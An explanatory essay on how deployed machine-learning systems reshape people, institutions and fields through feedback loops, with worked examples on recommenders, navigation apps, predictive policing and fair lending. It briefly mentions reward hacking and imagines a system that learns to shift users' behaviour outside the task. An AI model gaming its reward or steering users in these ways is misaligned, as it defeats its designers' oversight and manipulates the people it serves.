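# How AI systems reinforce people, contexts and domains, with or without reinforcement learning

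## What does it mean for an AI system to reinforce people, contexts or domains?

A *reinforcement effect* is a lasting change, beyond any single output, that an AI system people use causes in those people, in the setting where people act on its outputs, or in a whole field of activity. A video service that keeps recommending cooking clips may make some viewers more interested in cooking. Crime forecasts can change where a police force sends its patrols, and a news feed that favours certain headlines can change how editors write them.

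The term "reinforce" borrows from reinforcement learning (RL), a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, Nathan Lambert, Sarah Dean and their colleagues, who proposed the idea, argue that any machine-learning system can reinforce people, contexts or domains once it is in use, whether its developers trained it with RL or another method.

### Predicting and choosing

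In supervised learning, developers give a program examples with known answers. Training adjusts the program's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions match those answers as closely as possible. For a video service, each past viewing can serve as an example, with the video's length, content and popularity as the inputs and the time somebody spent watching as the known answer. The trained model predicts watch-time for videos outside its training data, but someone still has to write a rule that uses those predictions to choose a video, such as playing the one with the highest predicted watch-time.

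RL trains the choice itself. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) explain this with an imaginary video app in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley. A video starts when the user opens the app, and another follows whenever the user skips a video or watches it to the end. Choosing the next video is the system's *action*. The *state* is the situation in which the system acts or, more strictly, information sufficient to predict what happens next. The app observes only part of the state, such as which videos the user has watched and skipped, but not the user's mood. The *policy* is the rule that turns those observations into an action, and the *reward* is a number that scores the result. Total watch-time is the natural candidate for the reward here because the app can measure it but can't measure enjoyment.

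A policy need not involve any learning. Gilbert and colleagues first imagine one that a designer writes by hand, which shows recent videos on whatever topic the user has most often watched to the end. The user may tire of that topic, and will never see others that might have appealed. With RL, the designer fixes only the general form of the policy, a function from viewing history to next video, and an algorithm sets the parameters. The algorithm recommends videos, records how long the user watches, and shifts the policy towards choices that led to longer viewing. It has to experiment with some recommendations, because a system that always repeated its best guess would gather no data on anything else. RL researchers call this the conflict between exploration and exploitation. Barto, one of the field's founders, writes in his handbook article *Reinforcement Learning* that supervised learning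 has no such conflict unless the system also influences which training examples it receives. This broad exception includes any recommender trained on people's responses to its own recommendations.

The other difference concerns time. An RL system aims at a sum of rewards over a series of steps:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the present step, r₂ the reward for the next, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The *horizon* is how many steps the sum covers. Suppose one video holds a user for 60 seconds, after which she closes the app, while another holds her for 40 seconds and leads her to watch for 40 more in the next step. If only the present step counts, the 60-second video scores higher. If the horizon is two steps and γ is 0.9, the other video scores higher, with 40 + 0.9 × 40 = 76. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues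 (2022) point out in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* that supervised learning is a special case of this scheme, in which accuracy is the reward and the horizon is a single step. The sum then leaves out any effect a prediction has on later viewers.

Designers set the horizon, and a longer one is not always better. The Berkeley white paper gives the example of a self-driving car, which may brake hard just before each stop sign if its horizon is too short. If the horizon is too long, the car may drive well below the speed limit to prepare for a junction miles away.

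Real products often mix the two approaches. In 2022 Gilbert and colleagues wrote that Twitter, YouTube, Facebook and Snapchat matched content to users with supervised learning over a very short horizon. They added that many companies combined models that predict useful quantities with hand-written policies that act on the predictions, then *retrained* the models on newer data from time to time.

How developers train a system doesn't determine whether it keeps learning after deployment. In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) urge developers to let RL systems keep learning in use, and observe that most do not. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, played with a fixed policy. Such a model, whose parameters stay the same while it is in use, is *frozen*. By contrast, the makers of Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million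 requests a day, feed users' reactions back into training every hour and a half to two hours. Cursor Tab uses RL, but its reward covers only one step. RL, frequent retraining and a long horizon can therefore each occur without the others, which matters when someone attributes a social effect to "reinforcement learning" in general.

### Two senses of "reinforce"

The word "reinforcement" comes from experimental psychology. Barto explains that in studies of animal learning, reinforcement is an event that follows a response and makes the animal more likely to repeat it. Computer scientists adopted the principle that when a satisfactory result follows an action, the tendency to produce that action grows stronger. In this technical sense, the tendency that grows stronger is inside the system. If cooking videos get long watch times, training makes the video app's policy more likely to show cooking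 videos.

In the everyday sense, an AI system reinforces something outside itself, such as a habit, a practice or a social condition. In their 2023 essay *Three seasons of RL*, Lambert and Gilbert note that people describe the recommenders on TikTok and YouTube as "reinforcing" human behaviour. They also cite predictive policing and credit scoring, which they say worsen existing structural racism.

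The two senses often go together, but neither requires the other. In 1983, Barto and two colleagues used RL to balance a simulated pole on a cart, which strengthened a policy but not any person's habits. The hand-written rule for the video app contains no learning algorithm, but it could still keep a viewer on one topic for months. A reinforcement effect is a change in the world, so it belongs to the everyday sense. However, the change may be something new rather than more of what was already there, and it may be welcome, as when a viewer learns to cook from an app.

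### Where the idea comes from

The argument started with *How all machine learning becomes reinforcement learning* (2021), a post in Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects. In one of his examples, a company wants fewer paid subscribers to cancel, so it trains a model on those who seem most likely to leave. The model rewrites the subject lines of the company's emails, for example by adding emojis because many people like them. Some of the most loyal customers find the new emails annoying and start to leave. When the company retrains the model, the data include a problem that the model created.

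Lambert contrasted "coursework RL", in which a program acts, gathers data and updates its policy before the next attempt, with the practice of large internet companies, which deploy one model to many users, collect data, and train a successor hours, days or weeks later. Each model still influences the data from which the next one learns, and the delay gives it more time to do so. An error can therefore become more common in those data, and Lambert called this "reinforcement".

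He is more cautious in the post than in its title. He wrote that it was "up for debate and discovery" how far the familiar problems of RL appear in such loops. He thought that knowing RL might make shifts in user behaviour easier to diagnose, but did not suppose it would make them easy to prevent. The post draws on hypothetical cases and his own experience of YouTube, and contains no measurements.

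The following year, the Berkeley white paper based an argument about public policy on the idea. Gilbert and colleagues wrote that the main risks of ordinary machine learning lie in its outputs, such as an unfair decision about one applicant, while those of RL lie in its specification. The specification includes what the designers reward, what the system can observe and how far ahead its horizon reaches. An appendix argues that every machine-learning deployment carries the risks of RL, because feedback arises whenever people deploy and update a system. More recently, *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) gave a theoretical basis for one version of this claim. If users select the better outputs of a language model and developers train its successor on them, the whole process works as RL with an implicit reward.

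Calling all of this "reinforcement learning" (RL) can cause confusion, which Lambert and Gilbert tried to clear up by separating three uses of the term. As a *metaphor*, RL stands for the path to general intelligence; they recall a 2016 talk in which David Silver of DeepMind showed a slide that read "DL + RL = AGI" (deep learning plus RL equals artificial general intelligence). As a *tool*, RL is a set of algorithms that engineers use for tasks such as teaching a four-legged robot to walk or tuning a language model to human ratings. As a *framework*, it is a way of describing systems that act, receive feedback and change over time, and on this view "all deployed machine learning becomes reinforcement learning".

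The claim about reinforcement effects belongs to the framework, so showing that a given recommender was trained with supervised learning would not rebut it, since that is a fact about the tool. But because the framework's description fits every deployed system, we need evidence about particular systems to determine which ones change anything, and by how much.

### People, contexts and domains

Effects on *people* are changes in what individuals want, believe, do or can do. Behdin and colleagues give the standard example of a recommender that changes a user's preferences by repeatedly suggesting certain content.

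A *context* is the setting in which people act on a system's outputs, such as a police force, a hospital ward or a school. The usual example is predictive policing. In their paper on Reward Reports (a form of documentation for deployed systems), Gilbert and colleagues describe how the software directs more patrols to areas with more documented arrests, which can amplify racial bias in arrests. This changes how the institution distributes its attention, and it can happen without any officer's opinions changing.

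A *domain* is a whole field of activity, such as a job market, a science or a city's traffic. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) describes a news recommender optimised for clicks. Editors respond with more attention-grabbing headlines, which also reach readers who never use the recommender.

The division into people, contexts and domains is provisional, and the categories overlap. If a hundred police forces bought the same software, an effect on a context would begin to look like an effect on the domain of policing, and it would presumably change some officers as well. The categories are worth separating mostly because some are easier to study than others. Researchers can randomly assign individual users to different versions of an app and compare the results, and they can sometimes compare one police force with another.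 A domain may have no unaffected counterpart to compare it with, so the evidence tends to be weaker where the possible effect is largest.

### From influence to a loop

An AI system can affect a place without the place affecting the system. Gilbert and colleagues mention Los Gatos, a town in California where drivers clogged suburban roads after routing software sent them along the same short cut. If the software worked from a fixed map, the jam would not change the routes it gave later. If the software also takes in current traffic speeds, the jam becomes part of its next input, which creates a feedback loop. That loop can ease the jam if the software detects it and sends the next drivers elsewhere, or worsen it if the software treats heavy use of a road as a sign of quality and sends more drivers there.

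In a complete loop, the system's output changes something, the change lasts, and the change returns to the system as input or training data. In the video app, a user might watch more cooking clips because the app offers them. The change lasts if she still seeks them out a month later, or after the app has stopped pushing them. It returns when her viewing history, now full of cooking, determines the next recommendation or goes into the training data for the next model. Because viewing history is an input, the change can return even if the model is frozen. A lasting change that never returns still counts as a reinforcement effect, but the system can't build on it.

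Plausible stories of reinforcement often include only part of it. In his Interconnects post, Lambert reports that when he clicks on a topic he has not viewed for months, his YouTube feed fills up with it the next day. This shows the feed changing in response to him, but not whether the changed feed then altered his interests, or for how long.

Large commercial experiments can leave the same gap. *Action-Aware Generative Sequence Modeling for Short Video Recommendation* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a new recommendation model on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform that closely resembles the imaginary app. The model raised watch-time by 0.34% and user retention by 0.162% compared with existing methods, and the company extended it to all its traffic, more than 400 million users a day. The comparison gives good reason to think that the model changed what people did on the platform.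 But viewers may have stayed longer because their tastes had shifted, or because the model had become better at serving the tastes they already had, and total watch-time could rise either way. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to measure viewers' preferences separately from their use of the app, and keep measuring after the recommendations changed.

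## Why would a system that was never trained with reinforcement learning have such effects?

The broadest form of the claim comes from Gilbert, in an interview for Mozilla Foundation's *Reward Reports*, a profile of the documentation project of that name. He suggested that one can think of "any machine learning system, whether or not it is RL specifically" as reinforcing people, contexts and domains. His grounds have little to do with training algorithms. They concern what people do with a model once they have it, which Gilbert and colleagues describe in the Reward Reports paper in terms of action, objective and adaptation. With the effect on the world as a step of its own, the argument runs as follows:

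1. People or machines act on the model's predictions.
2. Those actions serve an objective that somebody has chosen.
3. The actions alter the people, places or things that the model makes predictions about.
4. The altered world supplies the system's next inputs, and often the data for its next update.

No step in this chain depends on how the model learned to predict, so the model could have been trained with either supervised learning or RL.

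### The short cut through Los Gatos

The traffic jams in Los Gatos fit each step. The town lies beside Highway 17, which carries weekend traffic to the Californian coast. A routing app predicts how long each road will take, but its predictions affect traffic only when drivers follow them. According to Gilbert and colleagues, drivers cause the congestion directly, while the routing algorithms cause it indirectly by predicting a short cut that works for a few cars but not for many. The app's objective also matters, because the same traffic model produces different routes depending on whether the app minimises travel time or fuel use.

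Town of Los Gatos' *Beach Traffic Questions and Answers*, a document for residents, explains that when the highway slows, the apps suggest the larger local streets, then smaller and smaller ones as these fill up. Each new route briefly relieves the previous one, but as more cars arrive, they all fill. The town banned some right turns on Saturdays, but only some of the apps took account of the ban. When it tried making a downtown street one-way, the apps sent drivers along side roads and back to the same on-ramps. Nearby Los Altos had early success with "Local Traffic Only" signs in a trial with Waze, until the apps adjusted. Residents elsewhere have tried to feed the apps false information, and Sanders (2018), in *Why traffic apps make congestion worse*, reported that people were putting up fake detour signs to keep cars out of their neighbourhoods.

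It is harder to say how much of the congestion the apps caused. In Town of Los Gatos' *Study Session to Discuss Traffic Alleviation Measures* (2017), the town's staff called them a new source of traffic on local streets, but also blamed population growth and the limits of the highway. On one busy Saturday in July 2017, speeds fell as the flow on Highway 17 approached 3,800 vehicles an hour, and the flow then sank to 2,400. That drop of 1,400 roughly matched the number of vehicles joining the highway at one of the town's junctions. Some of the delayed drivers would surely have looked for a way round even without the apps. Neither document compares Los Gatos with a similar town where few drivers use the apps, so the case illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how large the apps' effect was.

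It is also a weak example of a *lasting* change. A jam can return to the app as input within minutes, but the jam clears when the cars have gone. The town has such traffic on only 10 to 14 days a year. Its turn restrictions last longer, and drivers' knowledge of the back streets presumably does too.

### Control, behaviour and exogenous feedback

In their white paper, Gilbert and colleagues separate three kinds of feedback according to what changes: the system's action, the rule behind the action, or the world around both. A thermostat that reads the temperature many times a second and switches a furnace on or off uses *control feedback*. An engineer wrote its rule, which stays the same, but the thermostat can still respond to a cold snap that nobody foresaw. A smart thermostat also uses *behaviour feedback*, in which data gathered in use change the rule, or policy. It may use past readings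 to heat more aggressively in winter, or change how quickly it turns on the furnace to keep the room at a steadier temperature.

*Exogenous feedback* comes from outside what the designers specified. Lambert and colleagues suggest that people living with a smart thermostat might change their clothes and daily habits, and that other appliances might use more electricity because the house is warmer. Those changes can affect the temperature the thermostat later measures, which creates a slower loop around the fast one. Lambert and colleagues add that if enough households install these thermostats, the devices could change what people consider a comfortable home and how much power a whole region uses.

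With a chatbot, control feedback takes place inside the conversation. The model's parameters stay fixed while it generates each answer from the text so far, or as much of it as it can take in at once. The user's reply is added to that text and so influences the next answer. Behaviour feedback occurs when developers use ratings or past chats to change the parameters. Meta designed BlenderBot 3, a chatbot it released in August 2022, to improve in this way, and let users report biased or inappropriate answers. Lambert wrote later that year, in Interconnects' *RLHF, 'online' ML systems, and RL going mainstream*, that outsiders still couldn't tell whether Meta had switched the updates on. The exogenous feedback of chatbots includes their effects on web search and on many kinds of writing, which Gilbert and colleagues already noticed in early 2023.

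A statistician might call some of these effects distribution shift, a change over time in the data a model receives. Exogenous feedback is a narrower term for shifts that the deployed system helps cause. A harsh winter changes a thermostat's readings, but this is not exogenous feedback because the thermostat did not cause the winter.

Designers can change which effects count as external to a system. In principle, an RL system with rich enough observations and a long enough horizon could take its own side effects into account. Gilbert and colleagues doubt that this is possible in practice for a whole domain, but developers can do it for particular effects. Jane Macfarlane, who has written about the unintended consequences of navigation apps, told Communications of the ACM that she knew of nothing that had changed "inside of the machines that do the routing". According to Slashdot's *Why Google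 Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026), which quotes the news site SFGate, Google researchers have at least tested a change, rerouting a small share of Google Maps users in ten US cities to spread traffic more evenly. Their experiment made congestion part of the objective, whereas it is an external effect for an app that finds only each driver's fastest route.

Other changes create a feedback loop between a system and its users. Lovejoy (2026) reported in *Waze now learns your preferences, and gets more conversational but less chatty* that Waze had begun to learn individual drivers' preferences. The app already reacted to traffic, and now it also adapts to its users, who may have formed some of their preferences by following its directions.

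### What a horizon of one step leaves out

Because supervised learning amounts to RL with a horizon of one step, the mathematics shows exactly what it leaves out. In the discounted sum that RL maximises, the later rewards depend on later states, and those depend on what the system does now. RL researchers express this dependence as a transition probability, P(s₂ | s₁, a₁), which is the chance of reaching state s₂ after taking action a₁ in state s₁. With a horizon of one, only the first reward, r₁, remains. Let the state be the known facts about a case, x, and let the action be a prediction, f(x). If y is the correct answer, the reward can be the squared error with a minus sign:

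r₁ = −(y − f(x))²

Maximising the average of this reward means minimising the average squared error, which is ordinary supervised learning. The transition probability no longer appears in the formula, so training on a given set of examples produces the same model regardless of how much its predictions will affect the world. But leaving the transition probability out of the formula doesn't change the consequences for the people who later act on the predictions.

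Several other methods lie between this case and full RL. In an appendix to the white paper, Gilbert and colleagues compare them by the feedback each one takes into account. They define "control feedback" slightly more strictly here than with the thermostat, because a method includes it only if its mathematics accounts for how present actions affect later observations.

| Method | How it works | Control feedback | Behaviour feedback |
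|---|---|---|---|
| Online learning | Predicts each case as it arrives, then updates on the correct answer | Left out | Weak, since the method does not seek out data |
| Active learning | Chooses which cases to get answers for | Left out | Included |
| Contextual bandits | Choose an action for each situation and update on the reward | Left out | Included, with deliberate exploration |
| Repeated retraining | Refits a model to a population that the last model has influenced | Included, but over a single step | Included |
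| Offline RL | Learns a policy for many steps from one batch of past data | Included | Left out |
| Online RL | Learns a policy for many steps while in use | Included | Included |

Contextual bandits, which companies use widely to choose advertisements, can affect people in ways that their mathematics does not represent. A bandit tries out different ads and learns which ones people click, but its mathematics treats the next visitor as unaffected by earlier ads. If people grow tired of an ad, or learn to ignore that part of the page, the calculation does not account for the change. Gilbert and colleagues conclude that when a method ignores control feedback, all the effects of its actions become exogenous. Engineers then deal with these effects piecemeal. For instance, models of viewers' preferences usually leave out boredom, so engineers add separate rules that favour novelty and diversity.

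A supervised recommender that its owners retrain every night has a lot of behaviour feedback, while an offline RL policy that its developers never update has none. Whether frequent retraining corrects for a model's influence or compounds it is a separate problem with its own theory.

### "Human-driven RL"

In the cycle of deployment and retraining that Lambert described, engineers do by hand what an RL algorithm would do automatically. The white paper calls this "human-driven RL". The model in use corresponds to the policy, and the company's measure of success, such as clicks or renewed subscriptions, corresponds to the reward. Engineers keep the version that scores better on this measure. Even if every model was trained with supervised learning and only for accuracy, the series as a whole moves towards higher scores on the company's measure.

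This also means that engineers' habits become part of the learning process. In his first Interconnects post on the subject, Lambert repeated two industry stories, warning that the details might be wrong. He had heard that Facebook's engineers tended to stop A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on different groups of users, once the result seemed obvious. Stopping early favours the version the engineers already believed in, and that version then generates the data for later models. It also misses effects that take weeks to appear, much as a short horizon does. At Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, engineers had supposedly lost track for a while of which model had produced which data. Without that record, nobody could later tell whether users had changed on their own or because of an earlier model.

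The people in the loop can also be a safeguard, because designers decide how a prediction becomes an action. According to the white paper, this oversight can reduce *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well on its measured reward in a way its designers never wanted. The safeguard works only if someone is watching and has time to react. In February 2022 the same researchers wrote that companies could retrain large models daily at most. By the end of that year, Lambert was discussing Monolith in his Interconnects post. This system, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, keeps training after deployment on users' actions as they happen, and regularly copies the new parameters into the live service. Engineers still choose what such a system optimises, but they no longer approve each update.

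### Frozen models and changing users

Freezing a model removes only behaviour feedback. The model still reacts to its inputs, and the people around it still adapt. The white paper gives the example of a celebrity's face in a video's thumbnail, which may at first be a good sign that people will click. Once a recommender relies on this, makers of poor videos add famous faces too, and the face stops being informative. If the developers then freeze the recommender, it will keep promoting those videos, and their makers will still have a reason to produce them. The model has changed what people upload, and therefore what it can choose from, without any update to its parameters.

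The lasting change can also be in one user. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, describe an AI system and its user as *coupled dynamical systems*. Each has an internal state that develops over time, and the output of each is the input of the other. In their simplest example, an app shows a viewer one video after another. Her state is her attention span, x. The app's output is the quality of the video, q, and hers is the time she spends watching, y. Leaving out random noise, the model is

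xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + qₜ

yₜ = qₜxₜ

Her attention halves with each video, then rises by the quality of the video she has just watched. If the quality has been 1 for a long time, attention and watch-time both settle at 2. If the app then switches to videos of quality 0.5, watch-time drops immediately to 1, then to 0.75, 0.63 and 0.56 as her attention declines, and eventually approaches 0.5. Someone who measured only the first of the new videos would conclude that halving the quality halves watch-time, when in the long run it reduces watch-time by three quarters. If the app then returns to quality 1, she watches the first video for only 1 unit of time and the second for 1.5, so the effect of the worse videos persists for a while after they stop, then fades. Dean and colleagues chose the coefficients to build intuition and did not estimate them from real viewers. But the example shows that a lasting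 effect needs a memory somewhere, and that the memory can be in the user while the model stays frozen.

Dean and colleagues argue that neither of the usual ways of training a system handles this well. Supervised learning fits a model to a fixed set of data. Many recommenders, for example, represent each viewer's tastes and each video as a list of numbers and treat both as given. RL can represent the viewer's response in its transition probabilities, but someone has to supply those probabilities, and developers often use a simplified simulator. Most simulators of recommendation leave out the people who make the videos and assume that the available content never changes. A system trained in one of them could plan many videos ahead, but its training would still not account for the famous faces that its choices attract. If they are right, a system trained with supervised learning can still have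 such effects, and RL training does not guarantee that designers have anticipated them.

### How far "any" can stretch

Taken literally, Gilbert's "any machine learning system" covers too much. Suppose the video company runs a new watch-time model alongside its old one and stores the new model's predictions without using them. The argument fails at its first step because nobody acts on the output, so the new model reinforces nothing, even if it is biased or wildly wrong. Viewers might behave differently if they heard that the company was scoring them, but the cause would be the news rather than the predictions.

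Other systems fail to form a loop at a later step. People may take an umbrella because of a weather forecast, but this does not affect the weather, so tomorrow's measurements are the same whatever the forecast was. The forecast may still change people's habits, so it could have a reinforcement effect without a loop. In the reverse case, data flow back to a recommender and may change the feed a good deal, but the viewer does not change. Dean and colleagues exclude from their definition any model of this kind, in which the recommender keeps revising its estimate of the viewer's tastes while the tastes themselves stay the same.

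These exceptions matter less for commercial products, since companies rarely pay to run a model whose output they ignore. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) warns students that deploying a model "typically" means providing a tool that will partly or fully automate decisions, which seems about right. In the Reward Reports paper, Gilbert and colleagues make a weaker claim than the one in the interview. They expect their approach to be most useful where a system is data-driven and its actions have clear and automatic results, and they observe that software for scheduling school buses or assigning people to prisons often isn't data-driven. Even with these qualifications, any machine-learning system *can* have reinforcement effects once somebody acts on its outputs.

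### Is this special to AI, and is it really RL?

Even the weaker claim may sound trivial, because every technology shapes its users. Cars did so without any machine learning. According to the white paper itself, pedestrians largely gave up control of the streets to cars, and people came to see anyone on foot in the road as a problem. The mathematics isn't new either. Dean and colleagues point out that economists and engineers modelled such mutual influence in markets and physical systems well before modern AI.

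Adaptation makes a practical difference. A printed map of Los Gatos shows every driver the same short cut, even when the street is full. The navigation apps found new routes as each street filled, and adjusted when a neighbouring town put up signs. A recommender can do this separately for each of its users. But the difference is only one of speed and precision. A supermarket manager who rearranges the shelves after looking at last month's sales is doing the same thing more slowly, and would count as "human-driven RL" by any consistent reading, so the idea doesn't distinguish AI from everything else.

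This account is more defensible as a source of questions that could be answered "no." In Dean and colleagues' example, a single term in an equation represents the app's influence on the viewer. If her attention did not depend on the quality of the videos, that term would be zero and the app would have no effect on her. Researchers can estimate such terms. Dean and colleagues cite a large field experiment in Kenya in which Björkegren and colleagues measured how costly it was for people to manipulate the information that a decision rule used. They also cite Leqi and colleagues, who tested the common assumption that people's responses to recommended content follow a fixed pattern and found that it did not hold. The same methods could show that a given product has almost no influence. Developers who test only for accuracy on a fixed set of data will not learn whether their product influences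 people. This is a fair complaint about machine learning, though it also applies to other businesses, such as supermarkets.

Other critics may accept the effects but object to calling the process reinforcement learning. Finbarr Timbers, an AI researcher, told Interconnects that he would not count even reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of tuning chatbots to people's ratings, as "true reinforcement learning". He thinks RL properly involves exploration and the discovery of new knowledge, as when a program learns an Atari game from scratch. By that standard, a company that retrains its email model on last month's customers is far from doing RL. Lambert conceded part of this in his first Interconnects post. He suspected that commercial models, which have roots in supervised learning, do not learn from scratch as standard RL programs do, and he noted that they face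 a changing world, while a simulator stays the same.

The argument also applies to systems trained without RL, because none of its four steps involves RL. In some cases, the resemblance to RL is also formal. Repeated retraining fits the definition of RL if one treats the population as the state and the choice of model as the action, and Corrêa and colleagues gave a comparable result for language models whose users select the better outputs.

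The objection is stronger against the idea that these systems plan, which a reader might infer from the name "reinforcement learning" because a program that learned to win at Go did look many moves ahead. In his 2022 Interconnects post, Lambert imagined a system that learns it can change what users do elsewhere by prompting them repeatedly in one task, much as a billboard affects what drivers buy two weeks later. He wrote that machine-learning systems did not work this way at the time, although he saw no structural reason why they could not. A recommender with a one-step horizon may shift its viewers' tastes considerably, even though its training did not reward it for doing so.

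## What does checking a model's errors one at a time miss?

The usual way of testing a model would not detect such a shift in viewers' tastes. Developers set aside some examples with known answers, run the trained model on this *test set*, score each output separately and average the scores. Developers testing a loan model might count how many past borrowers it made wrong repayment predictions for, and compare the error rates for men and women. Each mistake they find is a *single-step error*, meaning that they judge it on one output alone and ignore what that output causes later.

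The average score is a reliable guide only if the cases the model handles in use resemble the test set, and still resemble it after people act on the model's outputs. The recorded answers must also be a fair sample. A bank learns whether an applicant will repay only if it grants the loan, so its files don't show whether the people it turned away would have repaid. A test set drawn from those files therefore reflects the bank's earlier lending decisions. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) calls this problem evaluation bias.

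The distinction Gilbert and colleagues drew between risks in outputs and risks in specification affects when a problem can be found. An auditor can discover an unfair loan decision by checking what a finished model does. A self-driving car trained with RL needs a definition of good traffic flow before training starts, and counting its driving mistakes will not show whether that definition was a good one. Gilbert and colleagues also ask whether conspiracy videos on Facebook cause political instability just by being there, or whether the company causes it by optimising a socially undesirable measure. Moderators can find the videos by checking posts one by one, but if the measure is at fault, every recommendation may be correct by that measure and so not show up as an error.

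Supervised learning has a specification too, because somebody decides what the model should predict. In predictive policing, developers want to predict crime but only have data on recorded crime.

### Two districts and an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled what happens when police choose their patrols from past records and the patrols then add to those records. They distinguish *discovered* incidents, which officers observe on patrol, from *reported* incidents, which residents bring to the police. Their simplest model has only discovered incidents, one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for every recorded incident in A and a black ball for every one in B. Each day follows the same steps:

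1. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back. The officer patrols the district of that colour.
2. If the officer finds a crime there, the urn gains another ball of the same colour. The other district gains nothing, because nobody is looking.
3. The next day's draw uses the new contents of the urn.

The model assumes, in the police's favor, that the officer discovers crime at each district's true rate and never records anything that did not happen, so every entry is correct.

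Suppose a day's patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in either district, and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. If the officer finds the first crime in A, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so A now gets two patrols in three. The proportions eventually settle, and from this start every final split between 0% and 100% is equally likely. A longer history makes the final split more predictable but no more accurate. With 600 red balls and 400 black at the start, A will receive about 60% of patrols indefinitely, although the districts have the same amount of crime. An officer who went to a random district each day would eventually learn that the rates are equal.

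If the chance is instead 10% in A and 11% in B, matching each district's share of patrols to its share of crime, as Ensign and colleagues want, would give B 52.4% of patrols. If the officer divided 1,000 days evenly, the urn would gain about 50 red balls and 55 black, which is the right proportion. But patrols follow the records. Once B gets 52.4% of patrols, it produces 54.8% of new records, and once it gets 54.8%, it produces 57.1%. B's higher crime rate counts twice, because it affects both where the officer goes and what the officer finds there. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share approaches 100%.

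But the proof describes the very long run. With rates this close, B's count grows roughly as A's count to the power of 1.1. If the two start with equal counts, A's records must multiply about a thousandfold before B has twice as many as A. The drift is faster if the gap in crime rates is larger or the system drops old records.

Both conditions held when Ensign and colleagues simulated drug crime in Oakland, California, using data from Kristian Lum and William Isaac. The district with the most records had 609 past incidents and an estimated 3.69 new ones a day. A randomly chosen district had 7 past incidents and an estimated 2.36 new ones a day. In proportion to those rates, the first district should have received 61.0% of patrols. When each old record had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, the simulated police ended up sending every patrol there. They did the same when the first district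 was compared with the one with the second-most records, although the first should then have received 56.7% of patrols.

A test against next month's records would not expose the problem. When nearly all patrols go to one district, nearly all discovered crime will be there too, as the model predicted. PredPol, the best-known product of this kind, uses mathematics adapted from a model of earthquake aftershocks. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats an explanation of why the method suits earthquakes better: "you have seismographs everywhere". Researchers can avoid this problem in a simulation because they know about every crime in it. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), set in Baltimore, measures accuracy as detected crimes divided by all crimes, a total nobody knows in a real city. In that simulation, patrols were less evenly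 spread after about a year than on the first day.

Reports from residents reduce the drift considerably. If they follow the true crime rates and count as much as discoveries, the equations give B 53.6% of patrols in the example with rates of 10% and 11%, instead of the correct 52.4%. For the two Oakland districts with the most records, the busier one gets about 60% instead of 56.7%. Ensign and colleagues are right that reports do not remove the error, but "runaway" overstates what remains. They suspect, though, that the model understates the error because it assumes that patrols do not influence what residents report. When they simulated PredPol, its allocations varied wildly between runs, and it still seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported incidents.

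### Correcting the records

Their remedy is to discard a larger share of discovered incidents where police patrol more often. When the officer finds a crime, the urn gains a ball only if a second draw differs in colour from the first. Suppose A gets 90% of patrols, B gets 10%, and both have a crime rate of 10%. Over 1,000 days, the officer finds about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The second draw discards about 90% of the incidents from A and 10% of those from B, which leaves about nine from each and matches the equal crime rates. Survey statisticians likewise give less weight to people they were more likely to sample.

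The method keeps only 18 of those 100 incidents, but a police force could use it without knowing how its software works. In the simulations, the urns converged on the correct shares, and PredPol's allocations fluctuated around those shares.

The correction relies on officers finding crime at the true rate wherever they go. If they record minor offences in A that they would overlook in B, discarding incidents according to how often each area is patrolled leaves that bias in place. Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that crime reporting varies by area and type of crime, and they accept that their solution might then fail. Their model also leaves out any effect of patrols on crime, and only field studies can show whether real police forces drift as the model predicts. The "correct" share of patrols also depends on their choice to specify the goal as matching patrols to crime, and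 counting errors can't settle whether that is the right goal.

### A loan rule that is fair today

In the urn model, the records change while the crime rates stay the same. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models decisions that change the people themselves. A bank lends to applicants whose credit scores are above a threshold. Repaying a loan raises the borrower's score by 75 points, and defaulting lowers it by 150. On average, a loan therefore raises the scores of borrowers with more than a two-in-three chance of repaying and lowers the scores of those with less.

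The bank's interests differ from the borrowers'. If a default costs the bank four times what it earns from a repaid loan, it breaks even on borrowers with an 80% chance of repaying. Lending to borrowers with a 75% chance raises their average score by about 19 points, but the bank loses money. Lending to borrowers with a 60% chance lowers their average score by 15 points, and the bank loses more. As long as the loss from a default is larger, relative to the gain from repayment, for the bank than for the borrower, lending purely for profit never lowers a group's average score. However, it denies loans to some people whose scores would rise on average.

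Liu and colleagues then required the bank to lend to the same proportion of each group, a fairness criterion called *demographic parity*. They used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, in which Black people had lower scores on average than white people. To equalise the lending rates, the bank had to lower its threshold for Black applicants so far that the loans reduced the Black group's average score. An auditor comparing lending rates when the loans were made would have found them equal.

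The result depends on the bank's costs. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank was more cautious with everyone, and equal lending rates no longer lowered the Black group's average score. Another criterion, *equality of opportunity*, requires the bank to lend at equal rates to the people in each group who would repay. It didn't lower the Black group's average score in either case, but Liu and colleagues show that under other conditions it can lead a bank to lend less to a disadvantaged group than it would for profit alone. They conclude that these fairness criteria can improve a group's scores, leave them unchanged or lower them.

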